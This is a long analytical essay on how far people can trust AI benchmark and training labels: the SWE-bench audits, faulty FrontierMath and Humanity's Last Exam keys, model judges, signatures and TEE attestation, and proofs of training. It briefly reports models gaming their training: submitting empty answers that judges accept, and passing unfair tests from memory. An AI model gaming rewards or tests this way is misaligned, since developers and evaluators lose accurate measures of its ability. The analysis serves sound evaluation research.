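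OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks. It recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, who first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its own engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on two possible faults, that the issue was too vague to test anyone on and that the tests would reject valid repairs. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave either fault a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. From the rest it chose 500, including as many of the hardest as possible, and called them SWE-bench Verified.

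"Verified" therefore meant that three people had read a task and none had raised a serious objection, which is an attestation about the tests. Rerunning the tests would not show a sceptic whether they were fair, and repeating the review would require programmers whose judgement he trusted. OpenAI disclosed this by calling the set "human-validated" and publishing the ratings and the instructions behind them. But people who cite a dataset tend to repeat its name and leave out the procedure. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified*, a web page describing the benchmark, summarises it as "500 samples verified by software engineers".

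The developers' approval also covered less than the name suggests. They did not rate whether the tests would accept a wrong repair, although they could report this in a box for other comments. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker looked for repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, and for at least 25.0% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, a similar collection that developers use for training. The attacker was searching for loopholes, so ordinary models would pass with wrong repairs less often.

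### The audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

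| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on a detail that the issue leaves open | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions |
| The tests cover work that the issue does not ask for | 18.8% | The programmers fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the issue describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The first example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. The original programmers had added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails before any test of the code's behaviour has run.

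OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, and tasks with unfair tests would be overrepresented among them, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be faulty. A model that could not guess the missing details would then score at most 83.6%, which is close to the level where progress had slowed.

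In 2024 the developers looked specifically for tests that reject valid repairs, but at least 75 tasks with such tests passed their review. OpenAI noted that year that the developers were not necessarily experts in the projects, though they had time to familiarise themselves with each one.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included information from the release notes of Django, the web software being tested, which mention that parameter. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, so a pass on an unfair test can be evidence that the model is relying on memory.

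In training, such a test would reward memory. Suppose a model produces 16 correct repairs for the pylint task, and only one happens to use the name "get_annotation". Under GRPO, that repair gets a large positive advantage and the other 15 get a small negative one. The model would learn to recall or guess what the original programmers wrote, and the log would show a low success rate, just as it would for a hard problem.

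### What a count of reviewers shows

Publishers often cite the number of reviewers as evidence of a dataset's quality. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a "rigorous human annotation process involving 93 software developers", with three on each task. The numbers are correct, but how much they show about quality depends on how the publisher combined the reviews and what the reviewers were able to notice.

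Suppose each reviewer overlooks a given fault 30% of the time, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to remove a task, as it was for OpenAI, a faulty task survives only when all three overlook the fault:

0.3³ = 2.7%

If removal takes a majority, the task survives whenever at least two of the three reviewers overlook the fault, which happens 21.6% of the time. If only someone who knows the project well would recognise the fault, three newcomers will all miss it, and the task will survive under either rule. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, the strict rule removes 27.1% of them. OpenAI accepted such losses and described its filtering as probably overzealous.

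The figure of 93 is even less informative, because no task had 93 reviewers, and each developer reviewed only about 55 tasks on average. The share of known faults that reviewers caught would be a better assurance, and OpenAI could have measured it by planting faulty tasks among the real ones.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a different set of projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in July it withdrew the recommendation.

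OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains how it chose the tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken overall.

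Neither count includes faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher. On the other hand, the engineers knew that every task they reviewed was suspected of being faulty. If OpenAI had mixed in some unflagged tasks, it could have measured how often engineers call an ordinary task broken. OpenAI did reduce the risk of confirmation bias by having the engineers form a view from the task, the tests and the stored solution before they read the automated analysis.

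The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, the fault that developers had not rated in 2024. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI did not recommend a replacement this time. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

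### Answer keys that experts wrote

An answer key written by a recognised expert is likely to get even less scrutiny than a test suite, because few readers could find a mistake in it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes as "crafted and vetted by expert mathematicians". A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, and scoring is automatic. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

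When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, because of an ambiguous question, a wrong answer in the key or a fault in the checking program. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI began a full human review. In June it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

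The 2% covered only errors that people had come across and Epoch AI had not yet fixed. It was low because nobody had yet searched systematically, and a reader who took it for an error rate would have trusted the key far too much. Epoch AI itself assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty when it estimated how many were beyond the models of the time. It expected models to solve at most 70% of the problems, however many attempts they made. It subtracted the 10% from the remaining 30% and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard. Since 42% of the problems had faults, these alone could account for the whole unsolved 30%, although models may have solved some of the faulty problems.

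*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a broader test, with 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. It explains that models were scoring over 90% on popular benchmarks, so subject-matter experts around the world wrote harder questions with answers that a program can mark. Other experts reviewed the questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check fully that the answer was right. A specialist can tell in that time whether a question is clear and seems difficult, but checking an obscure biology answer may take an afternoon in the literature. The reviewers approved the questions honestly, but their approval did not cover whether the answers were correct.

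*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an outside audit of the exam by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research. FutureHouse used its own AI agent and independent experts to compare the answers to all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. These proportions apply to two subjects, and a contradiction does not always mean that the answer key is wrong, since a published paper can also be wrong. The exam's developers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

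Ríos traces the errors to how the organisers selected questions, since they designed the exam so that leading models would fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. A model gets 80% of the other 950 right, so the organisers drop those 760 and keep 190. The model's answers don't match the 50 wrong keys, so the organisers keep all 50 of those questions. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240). If the model got 90% of the 950 right, the share would be about 34%.

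Developers who train on verifiable rewards face the same problem when they discard questions that a model already answers correctly. The remaining questions are harder on average, but their answer keys are also wrong more often.

### Rubric rewards

Experts also supply the criteria in a rubric, which a judge model applies to answers such as the reply about warfarin. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things a reply should not do. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes a common formula:

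reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose clinicians award 6 points for advising against ibuprofen, 3 for sending the patient to a pharmacist or doctor and 1 for plain language, and deduct 5 for claiming that food makes the combination safe. A reply that meets the first three criteria and avoids the false claim earns 10/10, or 1. The reply that Reyes approved might be in plain language but makes the false claim, so it should earn (1 − 5)/10, or −0.4. If the judge overlooks the claim, the reply earns 0.1. That mistake changes the reward by 0.5, while a mistake about plain language would change it by only 0.1.

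The developer takes the criteria, the weights and the judge's reading on trust, but the reward may look like the result of a check because anyone can redo this arithmetic.

### The case for cheap judges

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, from September 2026, reports experiments on whether the choice of judge matters. The researchers screened 52 models as judges and picked 12 for further experiments on medical, legal and financial questions. They used these judges to train language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the results as reference judges.

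One inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, came close to the best in most settings. Models trained with it scored an average of one point out of 100 lower than those trained with the best judge in each setting, and gained 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with it cost about $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. An even cheaper way of choosing a judge yielded 82% of the available improvement on average, but only 46% in one of the medical settings. The researchers identified both choices after seeing the results, so a developer starting a new project might not choose as well.

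A judge's agreement with the reference judges imperfectly predicted how well it trained a model. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more often than the expensive Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37, while the one Grok trained scored 0.46. Training with a very weak judge left the smallest model well below its starting score. When an 8-billion-parameter model acted as its own judge, training collapsed, although its agreement score on the hard medical questions was about 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's.

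The paper's experiments show only that three language models gave the trained model's replies higher marks. Because the paper calls the training judges "verifiers", the reference judges "golden verifiers" and the tasks "semi-verifiable", a reader could easily take the higher marks as a verified improvement in medical advice. The researchers make clear that agreement with a reference judge does not establish correctness. In a small check against human judgement, two experts reviewed 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 and found no errors, but the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as 6%.

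### Judges that accept empty answers

Other studies have found serious faults in model judges. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges tend to accept too much. One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Some also accept responses with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing an argument. Across four well-known models, the average false positive rate on such responses ranged from 6.0% to 80.6%, and larger judges were not reliably safer.

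Models can discover these weaknesses in training. In one experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. A judge can also get worse without such a trick. In another study, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers got stronger.

These findings are compatible with the success of cheap judges. Under GRPO, a judge that overrates every reply equally does little harm, but one that scores worthless replies above honest attempts does real harm. A rubric may make this less likely, because an empty reply would have to meet several specific criteria instead of getting one general approval. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the September experiments, in which most of the judges trained useful models.

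The same danger also appears in both bodies of work, since the model that judged itself failed despite its respectable agreement score. Researchers measure agreement on a fixed set of replies, but training then produces new ones that may exploit the judge's errors. A developer can reasonably use a cheap judge if someone else examines the replies during training. In the September experiments, the reference judges examined them only after training, and they might share some of the training judges' weaknesses.

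### What repeating a judge's verdict adds

Rerunning a judge with the same settings can show whether a developer reported the judge's score honestly. But if the judge overlooked the claim about food the first time, it will overlook it on every rerun. Repeating a sum is different, because the sceptic can follow each step and see why the answer must be 79.

Asking several models instead of one helps less than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they made many of the same mistakes. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

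n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation three judges are worth about 1.6.

A model judge also provides little accountability. A developer can at least use its name and version to find every reply it scored and score them again with something better. The judge will give reasons if asked, but they may not be what led to the score. It has no pay or reputation to lose, so the threat of an audit cannot make it read more carefully. Only the people who chose the judge or wrote the rubric can answer for the score. If a company reports only that "the model verified the answers", nobody has accepted responsibility for the scores.

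A unit test isn't accountable either, but that matters less because a sceptic can read the test, see which outputs it accepts and decide whether that is enough. Nobody can yet read a language model's parameters to learn which replies about warfarin it will approve.

### The defence of expert screening

Defenders of expert screening can point out that it removed many bad tasks. OpenAI discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks it screened in 2024. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened set, SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly the easier ones, so the gain was not only due to the remaining tasks being easier. Even in the 2026 audit, OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified "a big improvement" on the original. A developer who refused to rely on the reviewers' word would have been left with the original, worse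 set.

A benchmark with many faults can still rank models correctly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected FrontierMath were higher across the board but the rankings were similar. This is a weaker defence of faulty training data, because a wrong answer key affects what a model learns even if it affects every model equally.

The audits also rest partly on expert judgement. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's two reviews differed by 49 tasks, and the engineers agreed with the agents about the kind of fault in only 74% of cases. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse and the exam's developers arrived at different error rates, 29% and 18%. Someone who accepts these percentages is again relying on reviewers, and could again be impressed by how many there were, since OpenAI's audit used six engineers per task and the screening used three.

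But an audit can also give readers something to check for themselves. The accuracy of the 59.4% figure depends on the engineers' judgement of 138 tasks, but anyone who opens the two files can see that the pylint tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the issue never mentions.

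## Signatures and trusted hardware compared with a person's word

Medical labels are harder to inspect than the pylint tests. A developer who receives a file of them can't even tell whether the pharmacist named in it produced them, or whether someone later altered a few. Digital signatures and hardware attestation address this problem by letting the developer check some claims that a labelling company previously had to vouch for, but the developer must still take someone's word for others.

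### What a signature proves

The secret (or private) key that makes a digital signature and the public key that checks it are a pair of mathematically related numbers. An overview from W3C, the organisation that sets standards for the web, divides signing into three steps. When Reyes, the pharmacist, signs a label, her software does the following:

1. **Transformation.** It puts the record into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or the order of the fields don't matter.
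2. **Hashing.** It applies a hash function, which turns the record into a number of fixed length. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whether the record is a word or a book. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one.
3. **Proof generation.** It combines the hash with the private key to compute the signature.

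Anyone with the record and the public key can repeat the first two steps and test whether the signature fits the hash. An older signature method, RSA, shows how this works with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of the record is 4. The software raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

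The signature is 16. To check it, the developer raises 16 to the power of 3 and again divides by 33:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the record so that its hash was 5, the remainder would still be 4 and the check would fail. With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trial and error, so real RSA keys have hundreds of digits. W3C's standards use a different kind of arithmetic, but the private key is still used to sign and the public key to check.

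A valid signature proves that a particular key signed particular bytes. A sceptic can rerun the check without trusting anyone, but the check covers only what the signed record contains. If Reyes signs "reply 212: approved", someone could later put a different text under number 212 and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the signed record has to include the question, the reply and her instructions, or their hashes.

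### Credentials and revocation

A signature does not show who owns the key. The developer needs someone else, such as a professional register, to state that a certain public key belongs to Anna Reyes and that she is a pharmacist. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) is W3C's current standard for such statements. An issuer signs a set of claims, a holder keeps the signed credential, and a verifier, here the labelling company, checks it.

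Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." Verification establishes that the credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. In a separate step, validation, the labelling company decides for itself whether the claims meet its needs, including whether to trust the issuer. A fake university could issue a credential that passes verification, and the company would have to reject it at validation.

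An issuer sometimes has to cancel a credential. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes W3C's method. The register keeps a long list of bits and gives each credential a position in it, preferably at random. The bit there is 1 if the register has revoked the credential and 0 if it hasn't. The company downloads the whole list and looks up the position written in Reyes's credential. Revocation is permanent, but the register can keep a separate list for suspensions, which it can lift.

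The list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes. Most of them are 0, so the list usually compresses to a few hundred bytes. Its length also protects privacy, because the company downloads the whole list and the register can't tell whose status the company is checking. If each credential had its own web address for status checks, the register could see who was checking Reyes and when.

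A revoked credential doesn't mean Reyes has lost her qualification. As Longley and colleagues point out, an issuer may revoke a credential because someone has compromised the signing mechanism, while the degree behind it remains valid. The single bit that marks a revocation also doesn't show when the compromise happened. Suppose a thief copies Reyes's private key in March and the register revokes her credential in June. In May the thief can sign a false label and date it February, because the signer's own software supplies the date. Nobody can change that date afterwards without invalidating the signature, but it was already false when the thief signed it. To detect the false date, someone other than the signer has to record when each label arrived.

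### How a machine reports what it is running

Suppose the labelling company keeps its labels on a server whose software checks each signature, records when each label arrives and blocks later changes. The developer now has to know that the server is running this software and not an altered version.

Hardware attestation can provide that evidence. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the server is the Attester. The Verifier compares the server's Evidence about itself with Reference Values, such as the hashes of approved software, and applies a policy that might require the latest security update. The developer is the Relying Party and uses its own policy to decide whether to accept the labels. Birkholz and colleagues describe trust as a choice one makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice.

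A program can't give good evidence of its own integrity, because whoever altered it could also have altered its report. Computers therefore build up the evidence in layers as they start. Birkholz and colleagues give an example with three layers:

1. The computer first runs code from read-only memory (ROM). This code hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and then starts it.
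2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and then starts that. It must not be able to change what the ROM code recorded about it.
3. The kernel can hash an application in the same way, such as the software that stores the labels.

If someone alters the kernel, its hash no longer matches the Reference Value. If they also alter the bootloader to hide the change, the ROM code's record exposes the altered bootloader.

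No earlier layer has measured the ROM code, so claims about it typically come from an Endorser, usually the manufacturer, which vouches that the device measures software correctly and keeps its signing key secret. Components are called "roots of trust" when no Evidence exists about them and they depend on such endorsements. A developer can verify that the manufacturer signed the endorsement, but has to take its content on the manufacturer's word.

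Somebody must also supply the Reference Values. If the approved software is public, other people can inspect it and may be able to recompute its hash, but a match shows only that the server runs this version. If this version has a fault that shows Reyes the wrong reply, the hash in the report will still match.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The labelling company's staff control the server and might want to alter labels. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are supposed to protect against this. They isolate a program inside the processor, and many also encrypt its memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change the program's data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data. A TEE can also produce a signed report that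 it ran the code the customer wanted.

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each requires someone to install a device between the processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM work only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail affects the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. It also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, because that attestation relies on those TEEs.

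Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn from repetitions. On Intel's TEEs, the key for signing reports is stored in this memory. An attacker who extracts it can sign a report about software that the machine never ran. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, the TEE.fail researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

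The signature check worked correctly on that forgery, because the right key had signed those bytes. The assurance that only a genuine TEE could use that key had failed.

AMD and Intel both replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations. Intel wrote in a notice also called *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

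AMD had not promised protection against physical attacks and could point to a technical paper that already excluded them. But customers often want a TEE because they do not trust the people who run the machine, who can also open it. *TEE.fail*, the researchers' account on Georgia Tech's website, describes the purpose of TEEs as reducing how much users must trust remote servers they do not control.

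Sakurai, who works at a company that develops this technology, thinks it is unrealistic to wait for better encryption hardware. His alternative relies on guarded data centres, where the attacks are much harder. Existing attestation does not show who manages a machine, so attackers could pass off their own machine as one in such a centre. Under his scheme, the data centre's operator signs a certificate for each chip's unique identifier, and the Verifier compares that identifier with the one in the hardware report. A key stolen from another machine does not help the attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In tests, the extra check added about 5 milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors.

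This remedy adds another party whose word the developer has to take. Sakurai leaves physical security to the organisation and does not consider attackers who can get at its machines. If a cloud company hosts the label server, its certificate gives the developer some protection against the labelling company's staff. If the labelling company keeps the server in its own office and certifies it itself, the developer must again take the company's word. Birkholz and colleagues had already noted that physical possession makes many attacks possible, so owners may want to endorse only the devices they hold.

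Physical security does not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its reports.

### A signed and attested label

Suppose all of this works as intended. Reyes approves the reply that tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen with food. Her software signs a record containing the question, the reply, her instructions and her verdict. A server in a guarded data centre checks the signature, adds the time and stores the record.

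| Claim | What the developer can check | Whose word remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes's key signed the label | The signature | The register's, that the key is hers |
| Nobody has changed the record since | The hash and the signature | Nobody's |
| The register had not revoked her credential | The status list from that day, if someone kept a copy | The register's |
| The label arrived at 14:05 on 3 March | The server's signed record | That of whoever runs the clock |
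| The server ran version 2.1 of the software | The hardware report, against the Reference Value | The chip manufacturer's and the data centre's |
| She read the whole reply | Nothing in the record | Hers |
| She did not use a model | Nothing in the record | Hers |
| The reply is safe | Nothing in the record | Hers, until another pharmacist examines it |

The reply is dangerous, but every check passes. The developer wanted to train on safe advice, and the signatures add no evidence that the advice is safe.

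The record still supports accountability. The company cannot turn a rejection into an approval without invalidating the signature, Reyes cannot easily deny that the label is hers, and a second pharmacist can see exactly what she approved. But the record does not make her answer questions or let anyone overturn the label.

How much signing improves a dataset depends on how many of its errors come from tampering. Reyes's estimated false positive rate was 15%, so she would approve about 150 of every 1,000 dangerous replies. If someone secretly changed one of her rejections to an approval, signatures would expose that change but not her own 150 or so mistakes. Signatures would be more useful if the company had a strong reason to falsify labels, such as a developer that paid it only for approvals.

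### Proof that a person did the work

A developer worried about labelers who copy from chatbots might ask for a credential showing that a person did the work. The closest established technology is FIDO, a standard for logging in to websites. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, the user's device checks a fingerprint or PIN, and the website never receives either. The website therefore needs evidence that the device is trustworthy, which FIDO provides through hardware attestation.

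If Reyes has to touch a fingerprint reader for each label, the developer has good evidence that she was present when her key signed it. (A PIN is weaker evidence because she could give it to somebody else.) But she could have asked a chatbot for the answer and then touched the reader. In Bull and Watson's terms, the fingerprint is like the friend's testimony about the debt, since she can produce it whether or not she did the work. The same is true of a credential that certifies its holder as a real and unique person. It would stop one person from posing as fifty labelers, which would make a majority vote more meaningful, but fifty people could still all use the same chatbot.

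The company could also require her to work in attested software that blocks pasting, closes other programs and records how long each reply is on the screen. This makes copying less convenient, but she can still read the question into her phone and type the chatbot's answer, and the software cannot record what happens away from the computer.

Timing records are better at exposing carelessness than at proving care, because a minute on the screen may only mean that Reyes was making coffee. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all labels are careful, and that 95% of careful labels and 20% of careless ones take at least a minute. A label that took a minute then has an 83% chance of being careful:

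0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%

Once labelers learn about the timer, careless ones can leave the reply open. If 90% of careless labels then take a minute, the figure falls to 51%, and the timer is almost useless. Attestation does not help, because the software is measuring the time correctly.

A supervised test centre would close most of these gaps. An invigilator could take Reyes's phone and watch her read. Her claim to have worked alone would then rest on the invigilator's word as well as her own, which is an improvement if the invigilator has no stake in the labels. But supervision would be expensive, and intrusive for people who do this work all day, and a supervised pharmacist could still misunderstand the reply.

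Planted questions may be a cheaper way to find out whether a labeler is copying a chatbot's judgements. The company could include replies that popular chatbots are known to misjudge in a particular way. A labeler who keeps making the same mistakes is probably copying, though they could have learned the misconception elsewhere. With this method, the company checks the judgements themselves and needs no credential.

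### Linking attestations across the supply chain

In April 2026 the computer scientist Nick Vincent proposed linking statements like Reyes's into a record that follows a model from its data to its users. He envisages four main types of statement:

- **Training contribution:** who supplied a piece of training data, and on what terms.
- **Evaluation record:** who examined a model's outputs, how many and by what procedure.
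- **Output provenance:** which version of a model produced a given output.
- **Downstream use:** which model someone used to build a product, such as a health app.

Each statement would name the party making it, carry a signature and point to related statements. A buyer could trace a health app to the model behind it, then to the doctors who evaluated the model and the sources of its training data.

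Vincent's main argument is economic. Text is easy to copy, so its authors have little bargaining power once it is public. A rival can copy a medical textbook or imitate a model's answers, but it cannot truthfully claim that the same doctors agreed to contribute or examined its model. If buyers, insurers or regulators valued such claims, experts could earn money by making them, and professional groups would have a reason to keep their members' standards high.

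He also argues that buyers can't judge a general-purpose model from its outputs alone, because thorough evaluation costs too much. He imagines 30 medical specialties with 1,000 cases each, and ten doctors who each spend half an hour on every case. Evaluating one version of one model would then take 150,000 hours, or about $30 million at $200 an hour.

The proposal would help in a case like Reyes's label. When the second pharmacist discovers the mistake, the developer has to find every model that learned from the label, directly or through another model. If every developer had kept linked records, the warning could reach a company that has never heard of Reyes, and the maker of a health app could learn that its supplier had a problem. Few developers today publish enough about their data to make this possible.

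The links would not show that her label caused the app's bad advice, since thousands of other labels shaped the same model. They also depend on each developer's honesty about what it trained on, unless there is a way to prove what went into a training run. If four linked statements are each independently true 95% of the time, all four are true only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and signing them does not change that.

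Vincent accepts that knowing where an answer came from does not prove it correct, and that companies may chase impressive counts of doctors or licensed sources. He replies that the organisations behind the statements, such as medical associations, would have to police their quality. That could work if an association re-examined samples of its members' labels and withdrew credentials from careless members. If it checked only their degrees, a buyer would know that "260 physicians" was an accurate count but not whether the physicians' labels were right. Much the same is true of the 93 developers who screened SWE-bench Verified.

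His sample evaluation record lists the reviewer's medical degree, her 20 years of experience, the 100 outputs she examined and the 100 hours she spent. It has no field for how often she is right. A company that uses planted questions could add that figure, along with the number of questions it is based on. For Reyes, the entry would read "approved 6 of 40 replies known to be dangerous", and a buyer would learn more about her labels from that than from a valid signature on each of them.

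## Proving what data and computation went into a model

Knowing Reyes's error rate helps a buyer only if the buyer also knows which models were trained on her labels. Suppose a developer tells a hospital that it trained its medical model on 50,000 pharmacists' labels, left out all of Reyes's, and used 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The hospital can't check any of these claims by examining the finished parameters. It could repeat the training and compare the results, but that would cost as much as the original run, and the developer would have to hand over its data and code.

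Researchers have developed three ways for an outsider to check a developer's claims about how a model was trained: records that the outsider can partly replay, mathematical proofs, and hardware that reports what it ran. In most schemes, the developer first publishes a hash of the dataset before training, which is called a commitment. If the developer later substitutes other data, its hash won't match the published one.

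### Checkpoints and partial replay

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes it, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The developer also records the data used in each interval and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that works out each update, at each checkpoint. The outsider picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the next saved one. Repeating 10 intervals out of 1,000 takes about 1% of the original computation.

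The outsider has to allow some difference because the same training on the same GPUs can give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among many units and can add the partial results in a different order on each run.

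A forger can exploit this allowance to build a "spoof", a record that passes the check without the claimed training. If the outsider accepts differences of up to 0.01 in a parameter, a forger can shift it by 0.009 in each of 1,000 intervals, moving it by 9 in total, and still pass every check. A developer can also train on a private dataset before starting the record. Every recorded interval then replays perfectly, but the starting parameters already contain what the model learned from the hidden data.

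Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, widened the aim to "proof-of-training-data", meaning any protocol that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a model. In their scheme, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines training's random choices, so a forger can't pick a convenient one later. They also use the fact that a model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen. If the training record places a batch of data just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on that batch. Their procedures caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

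The improvement shows that the model was trained on the declared data, but not that it was trained only on that data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that such statistical tests rarely detect added data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that proving a model was not trained on certain data is an open problem. It also notes that Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the developer to disclose its data, parameters and code to the verifier. A developer might agree to show them to an auditor bound to secrecy, but the hospital would then rely on the auditor's attestation.

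Another scheme checks the training only if someone disputes the result. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, an auditor who doubts a model trains it again. If the two results differ, the auditor and the developer compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where the records diverge, and so on until they find the first disagreement. This takes about 20 comparisons in a run of a million updates. The auditor still has to repeat the training, and both sides have to control the rounding differences between their GPUs.

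### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a way for a developer to prove that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The developer writes the training computation as a long list of equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random challenges then test whether the values satisfy the equations. One common technique checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30. In each round the developer supplies a short formula, and a random number chosen afterwards halves the number of terms left to sum. A developer who started with a false total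 would almost certainly contradict itself before the end.

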